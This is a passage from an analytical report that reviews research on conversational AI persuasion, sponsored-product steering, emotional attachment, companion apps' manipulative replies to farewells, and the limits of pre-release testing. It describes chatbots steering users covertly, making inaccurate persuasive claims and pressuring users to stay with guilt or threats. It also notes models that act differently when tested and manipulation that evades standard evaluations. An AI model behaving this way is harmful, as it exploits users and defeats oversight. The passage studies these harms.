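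In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. They compared participants' final opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100, with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The models moved opinion by 8.34 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.60 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the models to be persuasive. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it talked with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written.

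Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion, but accuracy fell. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehoods do not seem to add to persuasion, since a model told to make things up was no more convincing. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation runs out of good ones.

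The study also deliberately recreated the training loop that can arise from users' ratings. The researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used its predictions to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. This is a clear case of strategic influence, and it suggests that controls on the largest models would not stop smaller organisations from using persuasive AI.

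In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 people each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and the two groups were compared with each other. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Gabriela Czarnek told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 2.3. That is roughly four times the effect of traditional advertising in the previous two election cycles.

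Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Few people probably had firm views on that measure, so conversation may change opinions most when they are least settled. After a conversation with a chatbot that supported the Canadian Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, the share of people who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 points. It rose by only 2.5 points when the researchers barred the chatbot from using facts and evidence.

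The researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts, but those supporting right-leaning candidates still made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, take this as a sign that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what models know. Checking each claim would not solve the whole problem, because arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as David Rand, a senior author of both studies, pointed out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The clerk's assistant could mislead him this way by giving him five true reasons to put off calling his brother and leaving out the best reason to call.

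Speed helps explain why models are now more persuasive than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, but the models' persuasive effect was 4.6 points larger. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 almost at once. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims participants heard had almost no bearing on whether they thought their partner had made things up.

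### From opinions to actions

People's beliefs can change without their actions changing, and vice versa. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted only people who finished signing on a separate website, where they had to enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

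The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05). Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A chatbot free to combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters, so a chatbot can apparently get sympathisers to act without teaching them much.

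The pattern is relevant to advice about personal life. The clerk may have no opinion about his brother to change, only an inclination to put off the call. An experiment that recorded his views before and after the conversation would show no effect, even if the conversation was the reason he did not call.

### The dispute over personalisation

In the same research, personalizing messages added little to their persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on personal details such as age, gender and party. On average, this added 0.43 points to an effect of around 9, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

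Akbulut and colleagues contrast the 2025 findings with those of Matz and colleagues (2024), who found that AI-written messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment, removing personalisation made no significant difference to which candidate people preferred, but it eliminated the chatbot's effect on how likely supporters of the centrist candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski, were to vote.

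Studies of tailoring disagree partly because they define it differently. Fitting a message to someone's personality is different from adding their age, gender and party to a prompt, and there is no reason to expect the same result from both. Results also depend on the baseline. A chatbot without a profile still adapts to a person by answering the objections they raise, so an experiment that uses such a conversation as its baseline measures only what the profile adds. Tailoring has more room to help when the baseline is a fixed message.

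Targeting relies on different groups responding differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that some earlier research disputes that they do. If a strong argument for a tax rise works about equally well on everyone, a profile cannot help much in choosing it. A uniform response seems more plausible for tax policy than for the clerk's quarrel, where the assistant can only give a relevant reason if it knows what happened. The small effects in political experiments are good evidence that a few demographic facts don't make a chatbot irresistible. They are much weaker evidence about memory, because none of the profiles came from months of a user confiding in an assistant.

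### Advertising and sponsored recommendations

Advertising gives companies a direct reason to steer users. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) say that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, although the industry earlier called chat advertising a "last resort". They cite estimates that 30 to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products.

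Users seem to dislike advertisements in chatbot answers. In an April 2025 survey of only 48 people, described in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% rated them unacceptable and 4.2% acceptable. Many worried about advertisements they would not notice.

Salvi and colleagues tested whether that worry is justified. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of more than 5,000, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so anyone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

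| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

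Switching from search to chat made little difference on its own to how often participants chose sponsored books. That rate rose substantially when the researchers told the chatbot to promote them. The chatbot praised the sponsored books, but caveats about the alternatives, or flat descriptions of them, were better predictors of a sponsored choice than praise was. Sponsored choices were also more common when the pitch was personalised. This adds to the evidence for the disputed claim that personalisation makes persuasion more effective, though the researchers did not vary personalisation at random. An advertising rule that covers only what a system says about the sponsored product would miss much of the steering.

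The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not statistically significant, and the labelled group's detection score was only 35.1%, perhaps because some participants saw the labels without thinking of them as bias. Labels may still help, since the researchers chose the sample size to detect differences of about ten points and could easily have missed a real effect half that size. They also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different recruits. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of where people prefer to see advertisements in chatbot answers, notes that disclosure has had little systematic study.

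Warning people about the chatbot may work better than labeling the product it recommends. A shopper who sees a "Sponsored" tag learns that someone paid for a book to appear, but not that the chatbot is talking down the other books. In the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to correct people's economic misconceptions by persuading them of the view most economists hold. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

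Users can also protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the tilt towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested. This remedy does not apply to harmful sponsored products. It also depends on the user suspecting that something is wrong, and most of Salvi and colleagues' participants did not.

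The stakes in the book experiment were low. Participants could swap their book for one dollar, and only 30 to 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as evidence that the chatbot had created real conviction, but it seems at least as likely that most people did not care much which book they had chosen. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade them. Someone choosing a pension might resist persuasion more, or might rely on the chatbot more because the subject is harder.

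### Paid experiments and everyday use

The most common objection to this research is that participants were paid to engage with the chatbot. Outside a survey, few people would spend nine minutes discussing transport policy with a chatbot, and those who did could close the window or hear the other side. Vargiu and Nai stress that real campaigns contain many competing messages. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain adds that people who volunteer for such experiments may differ from those who do not.

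These are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot could swing an election by 10 points. They apply less to general assistants, because people already seek out these conversations and return to them without being paid, as the clerk does when he opens the app at eleven. Political campaigns are also starting to bring the conversations to voters by using AI to exchange text messages with them, according to reports cited in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study of expert persuaders. The effect on actual votes is unknown.

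Another objection is that persuasion fades. In the 2025 political experiments, between a third and two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up their comparison of models with human experts. The models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The models had also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers had, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

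Fading matters less if the conversations continue. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a conversation moves someone by 10 points, that 40% of the shift survives each month, and that a similar conversation takes place every month. The shift just after each conversation would then climb towards

10 + 4 + 1.6 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

and would settle at about 6.7 points just before the next one. The weak assumption is that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. It might do less, because the model has used its best arguments, or more, because the user has come to trust it. Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on exactly this question, and Salvi and colleagues also name repeated sessions as a gap in their work. The two-week experiment by Zhao and colleagues followed people in everyday life, but it measured loneliness and social contact rather than persuasion.

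Most of these experiments exclude trust by design, because participants had no prior relationship with the chatbot and usually discussed a given subject with it only once. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, so a model might not be more persuasive than a friend or a doctor. But users may come to treat an assistant as a friend, in which case the same reasoning suggests that short experiments understate its influence. Emotional attachment could increase that influence further.

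Persuasion can also do people good. Research cited in the study of expert persuaders found that conversations with AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, though other research cited there found that AI can also talk people into them. The volume of facts that makes AI persuasive could also leave citizens better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with whatever would otherwise have influenced the person, and much political advocacy is already selective or misleading. A rule that limited all effective persuasion would restrict the assistant that gives the clerk sound reasons to apply for the supervisor's post as well as the one that talks him into the wrong pension, and a regulator could not tell the two apart by the size of the effect.

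## How repeated use builds attachment and dependence

In most persuasion experiments, each person uses a chatbot only once. The payroll clerk goes back every night, and whether that is worrying depends partly on why. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out again. The two usually rise and fall together, so if the clerk enjoyed his conversations a little less each week, he would normally open the app less often. If his enjoyment faded while his urge to return grew stronger, something other than enjoyment would be bringing him back. Addiction researchers look for this gap between liking and wanting because people can keep craving a drug or a bet that they no longer much enjoy.

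Wanting a system more than one likes it is a warning sign of dependence, but it doesn't prove it. People keep up boring physiotherapy exercises because their knees improve, and a long marriage can lose its early excitement while the couple grow closer. Dependence also requires that the person gets little benefit or some harm. Researchers therefore have to track how much people like the system, how much they want it, and whether it does them any good.

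### A month with a warm or a cold model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured these effects in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again about a month later.

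Everyone used the same open model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers set how relationship-seeking it was, on a scale from −1 to +1. They did this by shifting the model's internal activity, as Yang and colleagues did to reduce sycophancy. Its replies ranged from formal and distant to warm, with jokes, expressions of feeling, claims to experiences of its own and interest in the friendship. This method gives finer control than a written instruction, and users cannot easily undo it by asking the model to change its manner. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional matters or UK policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

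After the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell only about 3 points over the month, and the rest of the change came from participants getting used to the cold versions and rating them higher. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

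As a measure of wanting, participants rated every Friday how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. Averaged over the month, distress was 6.04 points higher in the groups using warm versions than in those using cold ones. It also rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster in the warm ones. The final week drove this increase, when participants were about to lose the model, so some of it may be ordinary sadness at an ending. People who had used a warm version also rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single conversation with a warm version had no such effect a month later.

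Kirk and colleagues added a test that did not rely on ratings. After the last task, participants could give up some of their time to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single conversation in a separate study, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. Overall, the warm versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. The test therefore only partly supports the ratings.

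Kirk and colleagues argue that users were not simply forming a friendship as their attachment grew and their excitement faded, because their sense of being understood also declined, when in a human friendship it would normally deepen. It fell by 1.70 points a week across all versions, and faster in the warm ones. Even so, people felt considerably more understood by the warm versions than by the cold ones, by 10.34 points on average.

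The moderate warmth setting of +0.5 scored highest for engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship, while the warmest setting put some people off. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a setting of 0.28. Ordinary assistants were therefore already close to the setting that produced the most attachment, and a rule aimed at effusive, romantic chatbots would not cover them.

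The conversations had no detectable health benefit. After four weeks, people who used warm and cold versions did not differ significantly in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social contact). Warm versions improved mood right after a conversation by 2.53 points more than cold ones, but this effect weakened over the month. Participants who talked about their emotions ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. Talking about emotions seems to have failed to improve emotional health rather than harmed it, since the policy group improved relative to people who had only one conversation, while the emotional group stayed about the same.

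Averages can hide a minority who respond badly, so the researchers also sorted participants by their individual trends. Liking and wanting both rose in 45.2% of participants and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the model more without wanting it more, and the remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less. Sorting people by the direction of two trends will put some in each group by chance, so the comparison between versions is more informative than that last figure. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern of dependence. When warm versions were combined with emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

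Making the model warmer in the trial also made it more sycophantic. On a separate test, sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6% between two settings slightly beyond those used in the trial. This matters for design rules because participants may have become attached partly to being agreed with, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of warmth. Participants were also paid to take part for a few minutes a day, whereas the clerk uses AI by choice and for as long as he likes.

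### What memory changed

Rules that limit chatbot memory are based on the assumption that memory strengthens attachment. Kirk and colleagues tested this by having another model summarise each conversation, including the user's feelings and the advice given, and adding the summaries to the chatbot's instructions. Participants rated the chatbot's apparent memory at 83.6 out of 100 with the feature and 33.0 without it. But memory had much less effect than warmth did.

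| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold | Memory compared with no memory |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.40 | No significant effect |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 | No significant effect |
| How helpful it was | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Seen as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 | +2.98 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 | +4.53 |
| Emotional health | No significant effect | No significant effect |
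| Social health | No significant effect | No significant effect |

On attachment, the researchers' discussion gives only a general verdict: memory improved some markers of the relationship but mostly had no effect.

Users often think memory matters more than the trial suggests. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed young adults who had dated AI companions. One woman said her companion seemed to care about her because it brought up small details from days before. Another said she grew fonder of hers as it learned about her. Both accounts may be accurate, because these relationships lasted months, while the trial's memory covered about twenty short chats. But people can also mistake warmth for memory. Among trial participants whose model had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold one.

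On this evidence, a provider that switched off memory but kept the friendly tone would probably leave most of the pull in place. The trial does not show the effect of a year of stored confidences, which is what most worries people about the clerk. Memory may also matter by making the system agree more with the user, an effect the trial did not examine.

### Why the trials disagree about loneliness

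Results in other trials range from relief to harm, partly because the trials compare the chatbot with different things. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites experiments lasting up to a week in which an AI companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. The companion eased loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. The review also cites a six-week trial in which a wellness companion app improved students' wellbeing compared with not having the app.

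Chatbots can look less helpful when they are compared with people. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. According to the review, the fellow students had an advantage because the pairs had briefly met face to face first. For the clerk, the assistant is best compared with whatever he would otherwise do at eleven at night. It may well be better than scrolling through videos, but it is probably not better than ringing a friend.

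The choice of comparison group cannot fully explain the different results, since one set of experiments found the companion better than a journal and the other did not. The timing of the measurement also matters. PsyPost reports that in the UBC trial, chatting with the AI reduced bad moods immediately afterwards but did not reduce loneliness over time. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern with mood and health.

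*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), a working paper from the Munich-based research network CESifo, reports the largest trial, which followed 12,365 French adults for 28 days. Half held personal conversations with AI chatbots and the rest went about their normal lives. According to Fortune (2026), the chatbot group found the conversations pleasant but reported becoming lonelier. Providers tend to collect users' ratings at the end of a chat, which would not have shown this increase in loneliness over the month.

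Longer use does not always leave people worse off. PsyPost also describes a study in which Replika users were significantly less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months, even though the comparison group had access to counselling and health education. The Replika users followed a set plan that included regularly sharing their feelings and completing psychological assessments. This may have little in common with open-ended evening use.

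Daily use of a companion chatbot can also leave loneliness unchanged on average. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks with either Replika or word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their relationships, whether good or bad. The average may therefore be a poor guide to how a companion affects the people most likely to seek one out.

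*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises evidence that people who are isolated to begin with can gain the most from having something responsive to talk to, but are also at particular risk when heavy, emotionally dependent use displaces human contact. The effect seems to depend on whether the companion fills time they would otherwise have spent alone or time they might have spent with other people. A trial that mixes both kinds of user could easily find no effect on average.

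*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, run by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The team randomly assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, and found no significant effect of these assignments. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. But the trial did not assign people to heavy use, so it cannot show that heavy use caused those outcomes.

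In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, though their emotional state and general wellbeing did not improve significantly. The drop in loneliness did not depend on their daily hours of use, but people who had held an account for longer benefited more. The researchers suggest that AI becomes built into people's routines over time, so removing it changes more of their day. If so, limiting daily minutes would be a poor way to prevent dependence.

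The trials' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. People usually enjoy the conversations, and any lasting increase or decrease in loneliness is small. None of the open-ended trials lasting several weeks shows a clear benefit over ordinary human contact, and the CESifo result is the strongest reason to suspect that frequent personal conversations cause harm.

### Techniques that keep users from leaving

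Attachment can grow without anyone designing for it, but some companion apps also try to keep users from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it could exceed half in very long conversations. A farewell signals to the software that the user is about to leave, at a moment when politeness makes leaving slightly awkward.

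The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two people classified the replies. Manipulative replies followed 59.0% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57.0% on Talkie, 31.0% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, the wellness companion Flourish, produced none.

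To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built, then say goodbye. The software replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, people read such an exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

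| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
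| Protests that it is too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five messages kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral goodbye did. Curiosity explained the extra use after the hint, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the others, often to tell the chatbot off. Enjoyment did not explain the extra use. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, even when the chatbot had pretended to grab their arm.

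The hint should concern regulators most. It kept people from leaving for about six times as long as a neutral goodbye did, without making them more inclined to quit the app, so complaints are a poor way to find it. If companies drop only the tactics that customers resent, they will drop the arm-grabbing and keep the hint.

These experiments show how to delay an exit, but not how to make someone dependent. The largest effect was a delay of about 80 seconds, at the end of one session that participants were paid to attend. The hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a relationship. De Freitas and colleagues did not test whether people who hear such replies every night return more often or learn to ignore them.

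The audit also does not show why the apps produced these replies. If a provider selected them because they kept users talking, they are strategic influence. But a model playing a jealous boyfriend may just be imitating the jealous boyfriends in its training text. The audit found no such replies from Flourish, which shows that a provider can avoid them whatever their origin.

To study what happens over months, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most of them also shared parts of their chats. From these accounts, Chen and Hiniker define relationship-based deceptive patterns as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that users act in ways that benefit the product rather than themselves.

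When one woman tried to break up with a companion on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself, which frightened her even though she knew it was not a person. The companion was playing a character that another user had based on someone with a mental illness in a book. Another woman's companion would pick a fight and then block her. She would use up her free messages winning it back and then have to pay for more. This case comes closest to a direct link between emotional pressure and revenue, although the study cannot show that the company designed the companion to do this.

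Other patterns are mild enough to look like politeness. Companions ended almost every message with a question, so the conversation never reached a natural end. They asked for reassurance that the user loved them, and several participants felt obliged to give it. One man told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what was worrying it, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to its supposed needs.

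About a third of the participants had formed their relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, so a rule that covers only apps sold as companions would miss some of these cases. The study had 16 self-selected participants, so it cannot show how common the patterns are. Some participants welcomed behaviour that others hated, including the sexual content. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully, match the user's level of intimacy instead of raising it, and stop ending every turn with a question. Lawmakers have begun to restrict some of these techniques.

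The hardest messages to judge are those that would be kind from a friend. "Did you sleep any better?" could be useful to a user, and it could also be the latest in a long run of questions that keep them from closing the app. A test for overt attempts to stop a user from leaving can work on single replies, but a test for repeated coaxing has to look at how conversations end and how often the user gets to end them.

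### Years, minors and the direction of cause

The effects of several years of use are unknown. Most of the randomised trials last one to four weeks, and the longest observational studies follow people for about a year. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later. They could not tell whether the company had changed its models in the meantime, so their data may describe more than one product.

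Relationships tended to deepen over that year. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the number who described their relationship with them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship a year later, whatever their original reason for using them. This supports the worry about general assistants, which many people first open for help with a task, but everyone in the study was on a platform built around characters.

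Evidence on minors is even more limited. The main trials recruited adults or university students, and it would be hard to justify assigning a thirteen-year-old to a month with a chatbot built to create attachment. The remaining evidence comes from surveys, which can show how many teenagers confide in AI but not how it affects them. Adult results could understate or overstate the effects on children. A teenager may have less practice at recognising when a chatbot's goodbye is manipulative, but may also lose interest in an app faster than an adult would.

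The most disputed question is whether heavy use causes distress or follows from it. Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so they would be over-represented among heavy users even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. Providers' counts of users in distress don't separate cause from effect either. Following people over time helps somewhat. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries every quarter for a year. 404 Media reports that higher chatbot use went with more loneliness in the study. But another problem could still cause both, as when someone whose marriage is failing turns to a chatbot in March and feels lonelier in June because of the marriage.

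Zhang and colleagues faced the same difficulty. People who kept up intensive use had lower wellbeing at the end of the year, and spending less time with others in person accounted for most of the link. The researchers see this as a sign that AI companions displace human contact. However, they measured chatbot use and in-person contact in the same survey, so losing touch with friends could equally have led to more chatbot use. The associations were also small, and 63% of the original participants did not return. Those who dropped out had tended to be heavier users with higher wellbeing at the start. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction cannot show what happened to those people.

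The randomised evidence suggests that using AI contributes to loneliness. Zhao and colleagues reduced loneliness by taking AI away, and the CESifo researchers increased it by assigning personal conversations with AI. Neither result rules out that loneliness also leads people to use AI, and in the clerk's case both effects are plausible. He started talking to the assistant at night because he had moved to a town where he knew nobody, and spending his evenings that way may be part of the reason he still hasn't met anyone.

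## What tests before release can and cannot detect

A provider that wants to know before release whether its assistant would leave someone like the clerk lonelier or easier to steer can choose among four kinds of test. The smallest is a list of questions that a computer works through in minutes, and the largest is a trial that occupies thousands of people for weeks. Only the larger, longer tests can detect the influence that matters most in the clerk's case.

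### From question lists to month-long trials

The cheapest test is a fixed set of questions. The tester sends every model the same written prompts and marks the replies using an answer key or a second model. Akbulut and colleagues list several such benchmarks. BeHonest covers dishonesty, MACHIAVELLI covers deception, manipulation and power-seeking, and DarkBench covers manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and tactics for keeping users in the conversation. Models can score very differently, as they did on Bhattacharjee and colleagues' sycophancy test. A provider can also rerun the same questions after every update, or after rewriting the system prompt, to see whether the score has changed.

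A fixed set of test questions misses behavior that depends on a user's history with the assistant. In a test, the model receives "Should I pick up?" without the quarrel, the notes or the eleven weeks of earlier conversation. Testers can supply some of this context by placing an invented profile before each question, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did. Passing a test with an empty memory is weak evidence of how the assistant will behave once it has three months of notes to draw on.

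Tests with simulated users take somewhat more resources. One model plays a person for several turns, and another grades the system's replies. PersuSafety, for example, tests whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks and how much outside pressure affects whether it refuses. De Freitas and colleagues also used a simulated user to audit companion apps. Because the tester writes the characters, simulating a thousand lonely users takes little more effort than simulating ten.

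But a simulated user can't lose sleep or grow attached, so the score measures only what the system does and not how it affects a person. Akbulut and colleagues argue that benchmarks are insufficient for this reason, since manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind. Simulated users also have only the weaknesses that the tester thought of. Standard tests missed the chatbot that Williams and Carroll's team had trained to encourage a gullible 2% of users. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

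A single session with real people directly measures a chatbot's effect on them. In the Google DeepMind study, the session lasted at least five rounds of messages. Counting manipulative cues can't replace such a session, because the count predicts the effect poorly. But Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they measure small changes and treat them as a sign of what might happen with more at stake. Participants also have no prior relationship with the chatbot, so the session misses most of the influence that such a relationship can have.

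Only a trial over weeks can show how people's responses to a model change with repeated use. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warm versions more engaging in the first session, but the appeal later faded while distress at losing the model grew. A single-session test would have missed both changes. Even this trial kept the underlying model the same throughout, which no commercial provider does for long.

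### How many people a test needs

Rare reactions are easy to miss by chance. If a share p of users draws out a harmful behaviour, a randomly chosen panel of n people contains none of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 2% of users and a panel of 100, that is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one such person, the tester needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which for small shares is roughly 3 divided by p.

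| Share of users who draw out the behaviour | Chance that a panel of 100 includes none | Panel needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

These are minimum figures, because a test can include such a person and still miss the behaviour. Suppose the harmful reply appears in one in five conversations with the vulnerable 2%. It then appears in 0.4% of all conversations, and the tester needs 748 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A person or a model also has to recognise the reply as harmful. If a model checks the conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 37 false alarms among those 748, which would contain about three real cases on average.

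Dependence is even harder to detect because it can't be seen in a single conversation and some people would become dependent on any version, so testers have to compare groups. If 2% of people become dependent on the old version and 3% on the new one, then by a standard calculation testers need about 3,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 people in their month-long trial, spread over all the versions. Google DeepMind divided its 10,101 participants among nine studies with three groups each, which makes an average of about 370 people per group. If 2% of them were unusually vulnerable, an average group would include seven or eight such people.

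A tester can manage with fewer people by deliberately looking for vulnerable ones. If a fifth of the panel belongs to the group at risk, 14 people are enough for a 95% chance of including one. This works only if the tester knows beforehand what makes someone vulnerable. It also means recruiting the people the system is most likely to hurt, which makes the ethical problem worse.

### Why a bigger panel cannot replace time

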